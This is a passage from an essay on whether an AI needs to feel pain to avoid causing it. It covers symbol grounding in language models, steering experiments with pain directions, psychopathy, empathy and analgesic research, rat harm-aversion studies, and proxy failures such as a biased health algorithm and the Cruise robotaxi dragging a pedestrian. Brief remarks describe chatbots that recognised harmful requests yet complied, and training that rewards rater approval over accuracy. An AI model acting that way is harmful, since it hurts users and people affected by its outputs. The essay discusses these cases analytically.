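Harnad built on the philosopher John Searle's 1980 Chinese room thought experiment. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined receiving messages in Chinese and following rules about the shapes of the characters to write replies that a native speaker would accept. He would not understand the conversation, and he concluded that a computer following the same rules would not understand it either. Harnad took the example to show that the symbols have meaning only for the people outside the room.

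Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the problem to language models. They define meaning as a set of pairs *(e, i)*, where *e* is an expression and *i* is something a speaker could intend to communicate with it. A model trained only on text is given the expressions without the intentions. They compare it to a very intelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two English speakers stranded on separate islands. The octopus learns to predict their messages, then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of them. It can manage small talk, but when a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help because it has no idea what the words refer to.

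This has not held up well as a prediction about behaviour. Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, an early language model, and got a useless answer. But the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière note in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that later models often give plausible replies to such questions. It is harder to dismiss Bender and Koller's other claim, that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects, however well it wrote about coconuts. Similarly, a system might write well about agony but be unable to tell which of three silent patients was in agony.

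### How an internal state could refer to pain

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that people call grounding, and argue that only referential grounding, which connects a representation to the thing it represents, solves the grounding problem. Connecting the word "pain" to a stored image of a grimace doesn't solve it, because the image is another representation that needs its own connection to the world.

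Summarizing the 2026 version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière give two conditions for a system's state to refer to something. The state must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes. Evolution, learning or training must also have selected the state because carrying that information helped the system. The second condition makes error possible. Smoke carries information about fire but can't misrepresent it, because smoke doesn't have the function of indicating fire.

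They argue that language models can meet both conditions. People who have been in pain write about it, so their text carries information about pain. Similarly, most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because others have told them about it. As for selection, developers train chatbots to give accurate answers, and training keeps the internal states that help them do so. If one of these states tracks whether an injury would hurt, and training kept it because it made answers about injuries more accurate, then on this theory the state is about pain, even if the chatbot has never felt any. The theory doesn't imply that the chatbot understands pain or is conscious.

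The selection condition is the weaker part of the argument when applied to pain. The people who rate a chatbot's answers read text rather than examine patients, so training favours whatever predicts their approval. If most of them wrongly believed that a procedure was painless, training would favour a state that tracked their belief over one that tracked the pain. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves suggest that a model's representations may not match human concepts, because the model may track whatever affects its reward. The harmfulness directions that respond to both malware and injury may be a mild example of this mismatch.

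In his reply, the blog post *Vector Grounding* (2023), Harnad agrees that people learn most words through other words, and says that about 1,000 directly grounded words are enough to define the rest of a dictionary. But he thinks direct grounding requires the ability to recognise and handle the things those words refer to. A robot might have this ability, but a system that only processes text could not. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (2026), Cojocariu accepts that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

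The two sides are partly answering different questions. Harnad asks when words mean something to the system that uses them, while Coelho Mollo and Millière ask when a system's internal state is about something. The second question is more relevant to whether an AI can reliably avoid causing suffering. A dosing system, for example, needs an internal state that varies with the patient's pain, and some process that corrects that state when it fails to match the pain.

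### What text preserves of perception

Colour is a good test of what a system can learn about perception from words. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave language models the names of some colours with their RGB codes, the amounts of red, green and blue that make up each colour on a screen. They then asked the models for the codes of other colours. GPT-3, which had learned only from text, did well. Other researchers compared 12 language models trained only on text with 14 models trained only on images. They could map the internal arrangement of one kind onto that of the other, and the match was closer in larger models.

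A matching structure doesn't establish reference, because it is easy to find a mapping between almost any two sets of things. Pains range from slight to unbearable, and pleasures from slight to overwhelming, so a model that had learned only this ordering could have learned about either. Text also contains facts that distinguish pain from pleasure, such as that people take drugs to end pain. But the model learns each of these facts only as another relation between words, so those who argue that its words refer to pain need the causal history as well.

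*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people blind from birth represented colour concepts much as sighted people do. This suggests that people can learn a lot about an experience they have never had. Harnad objects that blind people understand what others tell them by drawing on their own direct experience, such as touch. The same objection applies to people who can't feel physical pain but use the word "pain" competently. They have probably been hungry, frightened or lonely, so they know some bad states first-hand. A model trained only on text may have no such experience to draw on.

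Xu and colleagues also measured how much text leaves out. They had four models rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales and compared the results with ratings by people. Some scales had no direct link to the senses, such as how emotionally arousing a word is. Others concerned how much people experience something through a particular sense, or through actions with a particular part of the body. This table shows the number of scales on which the team found no evidence that a model resembled individual people less than they resembled each other:

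| | Trained on images | Non-sensory (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Action (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The models trained on images were also closer to people on scales related to vision. All four models are now old, so the sizes of the gaps may have changed. Pain has a sensory and an emotional side, and these results suggest that models learn the emotional side better from text. For example, a model may learn that a twisted wrist is bad more easily than how it feels.

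A model may also have such knowledge but not use it unless asked. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. The models mentioned emotions and internal states less often than people did, and relied more on word associations. The best model's answers had an average correlation of 0.38 with people's, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Larger models were not reliably closer, and accounting for image training did not close the gap. But when the models rated words directly on dimensions such as emotion, the best came within about 0.1 of the human correlation.

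A dosing system with this weakness could correctly rate how painful a procedure is when asked, but leave pain out when planning a patient's day. But listing associations is very different from planning treatment, so the study only gives a reason to test dosing systems for the weakness.

### What grounding pain would require

Harnad's account suggests how sensors could help. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can identify a zebra at first sight from the description "a horse with stripes", because the words in the description are already grounded. A robot with cameras and microphones could learn to recognise wounds, flinching and groans, and then define pain as the state that wounds cause and that makes people flinch and groan. Doctors rely on such signs too, since nobody observes another person's pain directly, but the signs can mislead.

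More sensors might not solve this. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people sense and do over their lifetimes, presumably including the nerve signals from every injury. A model trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would learn a lot about how injuries unfold. But its training would reward it only for predicting the recordings, so it might not represent anything beyond them.

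Feedback about consequences could help connect a system's states to pain. Some intensive-care patients recover and can report how much pain they were in. If developers trained the dosing system to predict these reports, training would favour states that tracked the pain over states that tracked only the pulse. Under Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions, such states could be about pain, or at least about the pain patients remember. If developers instead trained the system to predict only the index based on heartbeats, its states would be about heartbeats, however many sensors it had.

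Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of their summary, objects that engineers also tune simple feedback controllers until they work, and asks how a language model differs. On this theory, the burn-surgery program might represent something, but probably only variation between heartbeats. That seems acceptable, since the theory still distinguishes a program that represents heartbeats from one that represents pain.

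Some recent robots learn from perception and consequences together. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series. Developers train these models on images, language, the robot's bodily states and its movements together, so training preserves some internal states because they help the robot act successfully. A language model that only sends commands to a separate robot body gains no such states. However, a robot that learns to pick up cups gets feedback about cups, and its training would ground a representation of pain only if hurting someone counted as a failure and the developers could tell when it had happened.

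Véliz would add that the machine must have felt pain. Harnad's test does not require this. A system passes if it can recognise, handle and describe the things its symbols refer to, and Harnad accepts that passing would not guarantee that it had captured subjective meaning. This limitation matters little for "zebra" but more for "pain", because pain is itself an experience. A machine that passed the test could have the kind of knowledge of pain that Semler describes without knowing what pain is like.

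### Why pain directions produce words of worthlessness

If text teaches the bodily side of pain poorly, the pain directions inside language models might reflect this. Tagliabue and colleagues added their direction to all 25 models while the models continued neutral prompts ending with "I feel:", such as one about putting receipts in a drawer. Weaker steering produced words such as "lost" and "lonely". Stronger steering made the models call themselves worthless, unloved or a failure, and the strongest steering mostly produced repetition or nonsense.

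The models hardly ever mentioned the body. The team also built a second direction from more rigidly structured sentences. The words most closely associated with it included "burning" and "excruciating", but steering with it also made the models talk about worthlessness or being overwhelmed, with very similar results in 23 of the 25 models.

Tagliabue and colleagues offer two explanations. Physical pain may play a smaller part in the training text and in conversations with users, so representing other kinds of pain would help a model more. Alternatively, a system without a body may have little use for representations that help protect one. The rating results from Xu and colleagues suggest a third possible explanation, that text conveys shame better than the pain of a burn.

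The experiment's design may also have contributed. Only one of the five categories of pain sentences was physical, and the others were psychological, social, moral and cognitive, so an average over all five leans towards mental pain. Models may also be more likely to complete the words "I feel:" with an emotion than with a physical sensation. Researchers could test these explanations by extracting a direction from physical pain alone and steering models with it as they continue sentences about the body.

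The direction captures what five kinds of pain have in common, and a model could store what it has learned about kidney stones elsewhere, so the finding doesn't show that language models lack information about physical pain. Claude's response to different doses of Tylenol shows that a model can infer physical danger even when the user feels fine.

### The argument from death

People judge death to be bad without having experienced being dead, so experiencing a harm can't be a general requirement for representing it as bad.

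The argument requires only that people represent death as bad, which they can do even if they are mistaken, as Epicurus would have said they are. An Epicurean could reply that people who fear death imagine it as something they will experience, such as lying alone in the dark, so their fear depends on experience after all. This may be true of some people, but the comparison that makes Hilda's painless death at 25 a harm doesn't require knowing what being dead is like. The philosopher Thomas Nagel defended this comparison in his 1970 essay "Death", arguing that death is bad because it deprives people of the good things that more life would have contained.

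The argument only partly undermines the view that a system must be able to suffer. Véliz requires a moral agent to have felt some pain, not to have experienced every harm it understands. Her supporters could also say that someone who had never enjoyed anything would not see what the dead have lost. The example of death therefore doesn't show that a system with no experiences could understand why death is bad. It does show that understanding a harm doesn't always require experiencing it, so anyone who thinks that understanding pain does has to explain why pain is different.

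Death is also easier to ground than pain. Instruments can detect that a patient has stopped breathing, and hospitals record deaths, so developers can check a system's predictions against what happened. A dosing system might therefore represent death well and pain badly. If so, it would probably give too little opioid, because it would predict the risk to breathing accurately but miss much of the pain.

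### Which failures to expect

A poorly grounded system should fail mainly where text is a bad guide to the world. It might discuss pain expertly but fail to recognize it on a monitor or in a patient's face. It would have the least information about suffering that people rarely describe, such as a pig's, and would inherit any mistakes in those descriptions. A robot trained about bodies mainly from text might correctly state that gripping a bruised arm is harmful, but misjudge how firmly it could hold the arm.

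People can prevent these failures by keeping the text accurate. Suppose a nurse examines a patient and writes that he grimaces when staff turn him, and a system that reads only text uses the note to recommend a dose of painkiller. On Harnad's view, the note has meaning for the nurse but not for the system. The patient gets the same dose whether or not Harnad is right. The nurse's observation connects the system to the patient's pain, much as the volunteers in Mainz connected the factory robots' force limits to pain.

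A system that reads only staff notes fails when the notes stop matching the patients. If staff on a ward write "comfortable" about anyone who lies still, they will also write it about patients paralysed by a drug. The system would then leave some of these patients in pain, and nothing in its input would reveal the mistake. A system that also received heart rates, and later learned what recovered patients remembered, would have a chance to correct the mistake, whether or not its words meant anything to it.

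## What people and animals with reduced pain or empathy show

Researchers can study whether avoiding harm depends on feeling by looking at people and other animals with reduced pain or empathy. This is a rougher test than comparing a machine that suffers with one that doesn't, but nobody knows of a machine that suffers. Some people are unusually unmoved by others' distress, and a few have never felt physical pain. Painkillers dull pain for a few hours, and neuroscientists can silence part of a rat's brain. If avoiding harm depends on feeling, these people and animals should be more willing to cause it.

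### Psychopathy and the sight of tears

Psychopathy is a personality disorder usually described as involving callousness, a lack of guilt and poor self-control. According to *Putting cognition into sociopathy* (1995), psychopaths do well on tests of working out what others think, but their bodies react little to others' distress. Psychopaths can also suffer themselves, so the capacity to suffer is not enough to stop someone from hurting others, though it might still be necessary.

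The psychologist James Blair proposed in 1995 that most people have a "violence inhibition mechanism" that works poorly in psychopaths. Some animals break off an attack when their opponent signals submission, and Blair thought that a sad or crying face has a similar effect on people. Blair's *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy* explains that a victim's distress punishes the child who caused it. After enough of these experiences, the thought of hitting someone becomes unpleasant. A child who doesn't react to distress gets no such punishment, so they don't learn to avoid hitting.

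This mechanism needs only a way to detect distress and a penalty that follows detection. The child doesn't have to share the victim's pain, and an engineer could copy the basic design. But a penalty for tears relies on a behavioural proxy, so it has the same flaw as Véliz's robot that refuses to vaccinate children. Children presumably get past this stage by learning what tears indicate.

Blair tested his account with a task the psychologist Elliot Turiel had developed for children. An experimenter describes a moral transgression, such as hitting a classmate, or a conventional one, such as talking in class without raising a hand. The experimenter then asks whether the act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, most children distinguish the two kinds of act by age four. They say the teacher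 can permit talking but not hitting, and that hitting is wrong because it hurts.

Blair gave the task to 10 psychopaths and 10 other offenders in British secure hospitals. He expected the psychopaths to treat moral rules as conventions and say that hitting would be fine if the teacher allowed it. Instead, as Levy (2014) notes in *Psychopaths and blame*, they tended to say that no transgression was acceptable, whatever the authority said. They were also less likely to mention the victim's welfare when explaining their answers. Blair suspected that they hoped to be released and so wanted to show that they had learned the rules. If so, the experiment is weak evidence that they couldn't tell the two kinds of rule apart.

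A second experiment, which Sackris describes in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, fits Blair's account better. In 1997, Blair's team showed men pictures and measured the electrical conductivity of their skin, which rises with arousal. Psychopathic men reacted less than other men to crying faces, but about as much to threatening pictures, such as a coiled snake or an angry face. This points to a weak response to distress in particular, but it doesn't show that the weak response caused the men's crimes.

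### Knowing that harm is wrong

In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl gave 109 prisoners a forced-choice version of Turiel's task, so that nobody could make a good impression just by calling everything wrong. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he distinguished moral from conventional transgressions, but some components of psychopathy did, as did unrelated factors such as IQ. The researchers concluded that there isn't enough evidence to say psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

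*Psychopaths know right from wrong* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) compared how 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 people with no convictions judged dilemmas in which harming one person would usually save several others. Some dilemmas involved impersonal harm, such as flipping a switch to divert a runaway trolley, and others involved personal harm, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. All three groups accepted impersonal harm more often than personal harm, and they did not differ significantly on either kind. They also gave similar answers when asked directly how important it is, for example, not to steal. The team concluded that psychopaths understand right and wrong but don't care enough to act accordingly.

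With only 14 psychopaths, the study could easily have missed a real difference. On four of the 11 dilemmas where personal harm would benefit others, the psychopaths accepted the harm 20–40% more often than the other groups. The study's question, "Would you do it?", also concerned conduct more than knowledge. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) asked 102 students whether they would sacrifice someone and whether doing so was acceptable. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would do it, but no more likely to call it acceptable.

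Willingness to sacrifice one person to save several is an odd measure of moral failure. In Richens, Beard and Thompson's terms, an agent with no special aversion to causing harm would make that sacrifice, and Dawid and Senn would defend the choice.

Other studies suggest that the difference lies in how much weight people give a victim's experience. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopathic offenders were more forgiving than others of accidental harm, such as unknowingly giving someone poison. One explanation is that they give the victim's suffering little weight, so an innocent intention is enough to excuse the harm. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015) found that people in a community sample judged physical harm similarly whether their psychopathy scores were high or low. But the high scorers saw no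 moral difference between threatening someone and doing something harmless, as if fear were not bad in itself. That looks more like a gap in knowledge than indifference. An online study described in *Beyond Trolleyology* asked some people whether they found an act acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggest that personal standards and knowledge of society's standards both play a part.

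*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with a total of 4,376 participants. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgment was 0.14, so psychopathy accounted for only about 2% of the variation in judgments. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, so 0.14 may be too high. A separate analysis of questionnaires about moral values found a somewhat stronger, negative correlation between psychopathy and concern about harm (−0.26).

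The evidence moderately supports the view that psychopaths mostly know that harm is wrong but are less moved by it. On the functional view, their model of harm is largely intact but its negative valence is weak. The chatbots that recognised harmful requests and complied anyway had a similar fault. But the comparison doesn't show that a machine must feel something to avoid harm. Psychopathy weakens both a person's emotional response to suffering and the weight they give it, whereas a designer can set the weight a machine gives suffering independently of any emotional response.

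### Disputes over the size of the empathy deficit

Even the claim that psychopaths lack empathy is contested. Campos, Pasion and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy*, combined 477 sets of results covering 142,692 people. The table shows how far each group's average empathy fell below that of comparison groups, in standard deviations:

| | Cognitive empathy | Affective empathy |
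|---|---|---|
| People high in psychopathy | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Antisocial groups | 0.43 | 0.11 |

A gap of 0.40 is modest. The average person in the high-psychopathy group scores below about 66% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The second row is harder to reconcile with the view that shared feeling is what prevents harm. The groups defined by antisocial behaviour were nearly normal in affective empathy but did worse at working out what others feel. These are only correlations, and poor schooling, for example, could contribute to both the behaviour and the low scores.

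Larsen, McLaren and colleagues (2025) reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Do psychopathic persons lack empathy?* They reviewed 66 studies of 5,711 people assessed with the Psychopathy Checklist, the standard clinical tool. Of 1,672 reported effects, 89% were not statistically significant. The share of null results was slightly higher in studies with more statistical power. It would be expected to be lower if the null results arose because small studies often miss small effects.

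The review by Campos and colleagues included many people outside prisons and hospitals, in whom researchers often measure psychopathy with questionnaires. Someone who admits to being callous on one questionnaire will probably report low empathy on another, so some of the link between psychopathy and low empathy may come from overlapping questions. The review by Larsen and colleagues included tests of recognising emotions in faces. These are harder to fake, but they measure cognitive empathy and are weak evidence of whether a person is moved by others' emotions.

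Empathy is also a weak predictor of who hurts people. *The (non)relation between empathy and aggression* (Vachon et al., 2014) combined 106 results from adults and found a correlation of −0.11 between empathy and aggression, and −0.12 for physical aggression. Most of this research relied on a few self-report questionnaires, so better measures might find a stronger link. But self-reported empathy explains only about 1% of the differences in aggression, so Christov-Moore and colleagues' comparison of unfeeling AI with sociopaths has a weaker basis than it seems to.

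### People who have never felt pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain, who are born unable to feel it, often burn or cut themselves without noticing, so pain protects the person who feels it. Véliz's argument suggests that feeling pain should also affect how people treat others, at least if no other bad experience can play the same role.

Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested how such people judge others' pain in a 2006 study, "Is Pain the Price of Empathy?". The patients rated painful situations described in words about as highly as other people did, and were about as ready to infer pain from faces. But when they watched video clips of injuries in which the victim's reaction could not be seen or heard, their pain ratings were lower and more variable, and the clips upset them less. Among the patients, those with more emotional empathy gave higher ratings, a pattern absent in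 the comparison group.

In 2009 Danziger and colleagues scanned patients' brains while showing them pictures of other people's injuries and pained faces. *Walking a fine line* recounts that two regions that normally respond to both one's own pain and other people's, the anterior insula and the mid-cingulate cortex, were active in the patients too. The team reported normal responses in both, although *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* describes the patients' brain response as reduced. The more empathetic patients also showed more activity in regions along the brain's midline, which the team linked to taking another person's perspective.

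The patients therefore seem to rely on what they have learned about injuries, on other people's expressions and on imagining another's point of view. *Pain suffering and the self* similarly suggests that thinking about someone's experience can produce distress without any matching sensation, because people born without a limb are distressed by pictures of injuries to that limb.

These results count against the claim that a being must have felt pain to recognise it in others or to care about it. But the patients underestimated injuries when the victim showed no reaction, and a machine that had learned about pain from descriptions and faces might do the same, for example when the victim is paralysed. Information from surgeons and nurses, who know roughly how much each operation hurts, could reduce the error. The evidence doesn't extend to a machine that feels nothing at all, because everyone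 who can take part in an experiment is capable of some kind of bad experience.

### Painkillers and empathy

Drugs allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can assign them at random. *Acetaminophen study yields new insights into neurobiological underpinnings of empathy* describes an experiment in which Mischkowski, Crocker and Way gave students either 1,000 mg of acetaminophen (paracetamol) or a placebo. The students then heard short blasts of loud noise and rated how unpleasant the noise was. Those who had taken the drug found it less unpleasant and thought another participant would too. They also reported less distress and concern for others who had to hear it.

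Part of this could be ordinary inference. When people judge how bad a noise is for someone else, they tend to start from how bad it is for them, so a drug that makes the noise less unpleasant will lower both estimates. The drop in concern is harder to explain this way, although people reasonably feel less concern about something they think is mild. A later study by the same team, *A Social Analgesic?*, found that the drug also reduced people's pleasure at others' good fortune. This suggests that the drug dulls emotion in general, with no special role for pain. The team cautioned that the finding needed replication.

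*Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain* describes a study in which researchers put a gel on the right hands of 45 people and convinced them that it was a painkiller. The gel contained no drug, but it reduced the pain they felt in that hand. The participants then looked at pictures of other people's hands in painful situations. Their ratings and brain activity showed no less empathy for right hands than for left ones. The study tested only for an effect specific to one hand, so the placebo could still have weakened empathy for both.

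Being in more pain doesn't reliably make people more concerned for others either. In *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury*, chronic pain made participants less inclined to respond helpfully to others. People in constant pain may have little attention left for others. A machine that felt pain might have the same problem, but one that only estimated a patient's pain would not.

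The drug studies show that a person's own state can bias their estimate of someone else's, which is a reason to calibrate a machine against patients' reports. They don't show that people on paracetamol are more dangerous, because none of the studies gave anyone the chance to hurt someone.

### Rats that avoid shocking other rats

The rat experiments measure harmful actions directly. Julen Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues (2020) let rats choose between two levers that gave equal amounts of food. They then set each rat's preferred lever to also give an electric shock to a rat in the next compartment. According to *Exploring rodent prosociality*, both males and females pressed the harmful lever less often after that. The rats still avoided the harmful lever when it gave two pellets and the other gave one, but not when it gave three.

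An earlier study by the same laboratory, *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (Carrillo, Han and colleagues, 2019), had identified a part of the brain that might be responsible. The team recorded neurons there that responded both when a rat was in pain and when it saw another rat receive shocks. Most of these neurons did not respond to a sound that the rat had learned to fear, so they weren't just signalling danger. The team also trained a decoder, much like a probe on a language model, on activity recorded while a rat watched another being shocked. The decoder could then read the intensity of the rat's own pain. By contrast, Tagliabue and colleagues' pain direction in language models fell when the user was suffering.

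When Hernandez-Lallement's team silenced this region with a drug, the rats avoided the harmful lever less. They could still adjust their choices when the rewards changed, so the drug had not simply left them unable to learn. This ablation is evidence that a representation of another's pain normally holds back harmful actions, and it is better evidence than any of the language-model experiments provide.

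It is less clear what the rats were avoiding. A rat might dislike its neighbour's squeals as a person dislikes a car alarm, and it might press the lever willingly if the neighbour suffered in silence, in which case the squeals would be a proxy for the suffering. Reliability also depends on how strong the aversion is. These rats had a brain region that linked another's pain to their own, but two extra pellets were enough to outweigh the aversion.

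Rats that had been shocked themselves avoided the harmful lever more. This is the best animal evidence for Véliz's view that one must feel pain to understand inflicting it. But being shocked may have taught the rats what a neighbour's squeals meant, just as Yoshida and Man's agents learned to read a partner's expressions from their own. A machine could learn this from patients' descriptions of their pain.

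Natural selection modifies what an animal already has, and the ancestors of rats and humans had circuits that made their own injuries unpleasant. Connecting those circuits to the sight and sound of another's injury probably took fewer changes than building a separate system. That would explain why silencing one brain region affects responses to both the animal's own injuries and another's, but it doesn't show that every being that avoids causing pain must work this way. A programmer can penalize an AI directly for another's predicted pain. The rat results show that the penalty has to affect the AI's choices and be large enough to outweigh competing rewards.

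### Prinz and Bloom against empathy

The philosopher Jesse Prinz argues that people don't need empathy to make moral judgments. In "Is Empathy Necessary for Morality?" (2011), he points out that people condemn tax evasion without picturing anyone who suffers from it. They also object when someone wrongs them, which doesn't require empathy. He doubts that Blair's work shows otherwise, because psychopaths feel several emotions weakly, including fear and sadness, and any of these deficits could explain their behaviour.

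Prinz thinks moral judgments consist of emotions such as anger and guilt, and that anger is often a stronger motive than empathy. On his view, a machine that only predicted and avoided harm would not be making moral judgments. It could still spare people pain, because his argument is only about what a moral judgment is.

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that feeling what others feel often makes people act worse. He compares empathy to a spotlight because it focuses on one person and neglects everyone else, and people tend to feel it for those who are nearby, attractive or similar to themselves. He cites an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues. Participants heard about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old girl with a fatal illness who was waiting for treatment that would make her more comfortable. They could move her up the waiting list, ahead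 of children who had waited longer or needed the treatment more. About a third did so when asked to stay objective, compared with about three quarters when asked to imagine how she felt.

Bloom recommends compassion instead, by which he means caring about people's welfare without sharing their feelings. A parent can comfort a child who is terrified of a dog without being afraid of the dog. His position is close to the functional view. But the people Bloom has in mind have all felt pain and fear, and may have learned to care from those experiences. Bloom shows that shared feeling is a poor guide to whom to help, but he doesn't establish that someone who had never felt anything would want to help.

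In a machine, that motive has to come from its objective, and the bias Bloom describes could come from its sensors. A dosing system that responded most to visible distress would treat a patient who groans before one who lies still. Giving equal weight to equal predicted pain would remove this bias only if the system could predict the quiet patient's pain as accurately as the groaning patient's.

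## When proxies failed, was a representation of suffering what was missing?

A dosing system might neglect a quiet patient because its sensors miss the pain, because its objective gives pain too little weight, or because it classifies a paralysed patient as asleep. Giving the system a representation of suffering that counts against its actions would directly fix only the second problem. When a real system hurts someone, it helps to ask whether such a representation would have changed the outcome with the same sensors, and whether something simpler would have worked as well.

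### Health spending in place of illness

American health systems use commercial software to decide which patients with complex needs get extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). The software scored patients by how much their care was likely to cost. Sick people usually need more care, but Black patients in the United States have less access to it than white patients, so less money is spent on them when they are equally ill. The software therefore ranked them as healthier than they were. At the score that automatically qualified patients for extra help, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

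The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so it was accurate by its own standard. It also had information about illness, since its inputs included patients' diagnoses, but illness affected the score only to the extent that it predicted spending. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about omitted attributes describes a more extreme version of this problem, in which a system drives whatever its objective omits to the lowest possible level, whereas this software only ranked people.

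Obermeyer and colleagues trained new predictors on the same data to find out how much the choice of target mattered. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the predictor estimated total costs, and 26.7% when it estimated the number of active chronic conditions. The often-quoted increase from 17.7% to 46.5% is their calculation of what would happen if the disparity disappeared entirely, not a result of retraining. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. An index that combined predicted costs with predicted health reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

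A better proxy fixed most of the problem, though neither version of the software represented suffering. Under the new target, a patient with one agonising condition could still rank below a patient with four mild ones, and a system that predicted suffering might rank them correctly. But the case mainly shows that designers should choose a target close to what they care about and check it separately for different groups of patients.

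### Training on reports of pain

Two members of that team later joined a study of knee pain that used a target much closer to suffering. Doctors usually judge the severity of osteoarthritis from an X-ray, using a standard grade that researchers developed decades ago with white British patients. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from something inside the knee that the grade misses.

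The researchers trained a neural network to predict, from an X-ray alone, how much pain the patient reported in that knee. They developed it on 25,049 images from 2,877 people and tested it on 11,320 images from 1,295 others. On a 100-point scale, the average difference in pain between Black patients and other patients was 10.6 points. Adjusting for the standard grade reduced this difference by only 9%, to 9.7 points, whereas adjusting for the network's prediction reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points. Much of the unexplained pain therefore did have causes inside the knee.

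This could affect treatment, because patients with higher grades are more likely to get a knee replacement. In a simulation that replaced the grade with the network's score and counted the same number of knees as severe, the share of Black patients' knees eligible for surgery rose from 11% to 22%. The researchers did not test whether the additional patients would benefit.

The X-rays contained the missing information, but the grade left it out. The network recovered some of it because training rewarded it for matching patients' reports of pain. Under Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions, some of its internal states could therefore be about pain, or at least about the signs of pain visible in a knee. This is good evidence for grounding medical systems in patients' reports.

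The network is weaker evidence for the functional view as a whole, because nothing in it counts pain as bad. One could also say that reported pain is just a better proxy than the grade. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade, and the researchers could not tell which features of the knee it was using. When trained without Black patients, it accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for diverse training sets of the same size.

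### The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Then it started to pull over with her still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She was seriously injured but survived.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that before the first collision the robotaxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked the woman and the car that hit her. But it then misclassified its own collision with her as a side impact, after which it was supposed to move out of traffic. Had it classified the collision correctly, it would have made an emergency stop. Fox Business' *Analysis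 reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the robotaxi failed to detect the woman's location and was wrong about its own.

The proxy here was the type of collision, which the car used to decide whether it was safe to move. This often works, since a car with a scraped door is a hazard if left in the middle of the road. It failed here because the car misjudged what had happened. If its software had ruled out anyone being underneath, even an enormous penalty for hurting people would have made no difference, because the software would have predicted no injury from pulling over.

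A penalty could have helped if the software had kept track of its uncertainty. Suppose the penalty is 1 for blocking a lane for a few minutes and 1,000 for dragging a person. Pulling over is then worthwhile only if the chance that someone is under the car is below one in a thousand. The car had been tracking a pedestrian moments before it hit something and had then lost track of her, so a sensible estimate would have been far higher. A system that kept a record of the woman and gave enough weight to injuring her would have stayed still. But if the software reduced the collision to a single label, as the description of Exponent's findings suggests, no later step could have taken the uncertainty into account.

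A simple rule would also have worked. In November 2023, Cruise recalled its 950 cars for a software update that made them stay where they were after more kinds of crash. A car can follow this rule without representing why dragging someone is bad, but engineers have to think of the situation to write the rule, and in this case they did so after it had happened.

Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who analysed the reports Cruise had commissioned, concludes that after a crash, a driverless car needs sensing and inference that give it an accurate model of the scene, including anyone it may have hit. He also thinks the car's automatic response was too aggressive. Exponent said that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact of some kind and investigated before driving on.

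That comparison is fair, but people did not behave well throughout the incident either. The driver who first hit the woman left the scene. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because, it said, the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise repeated that accusation in its statement on the investigation. Everyone involved in those decisions was capable of suffering, and presumably knew what it would be like to be trapped under a car.

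### The cat under the Waymo

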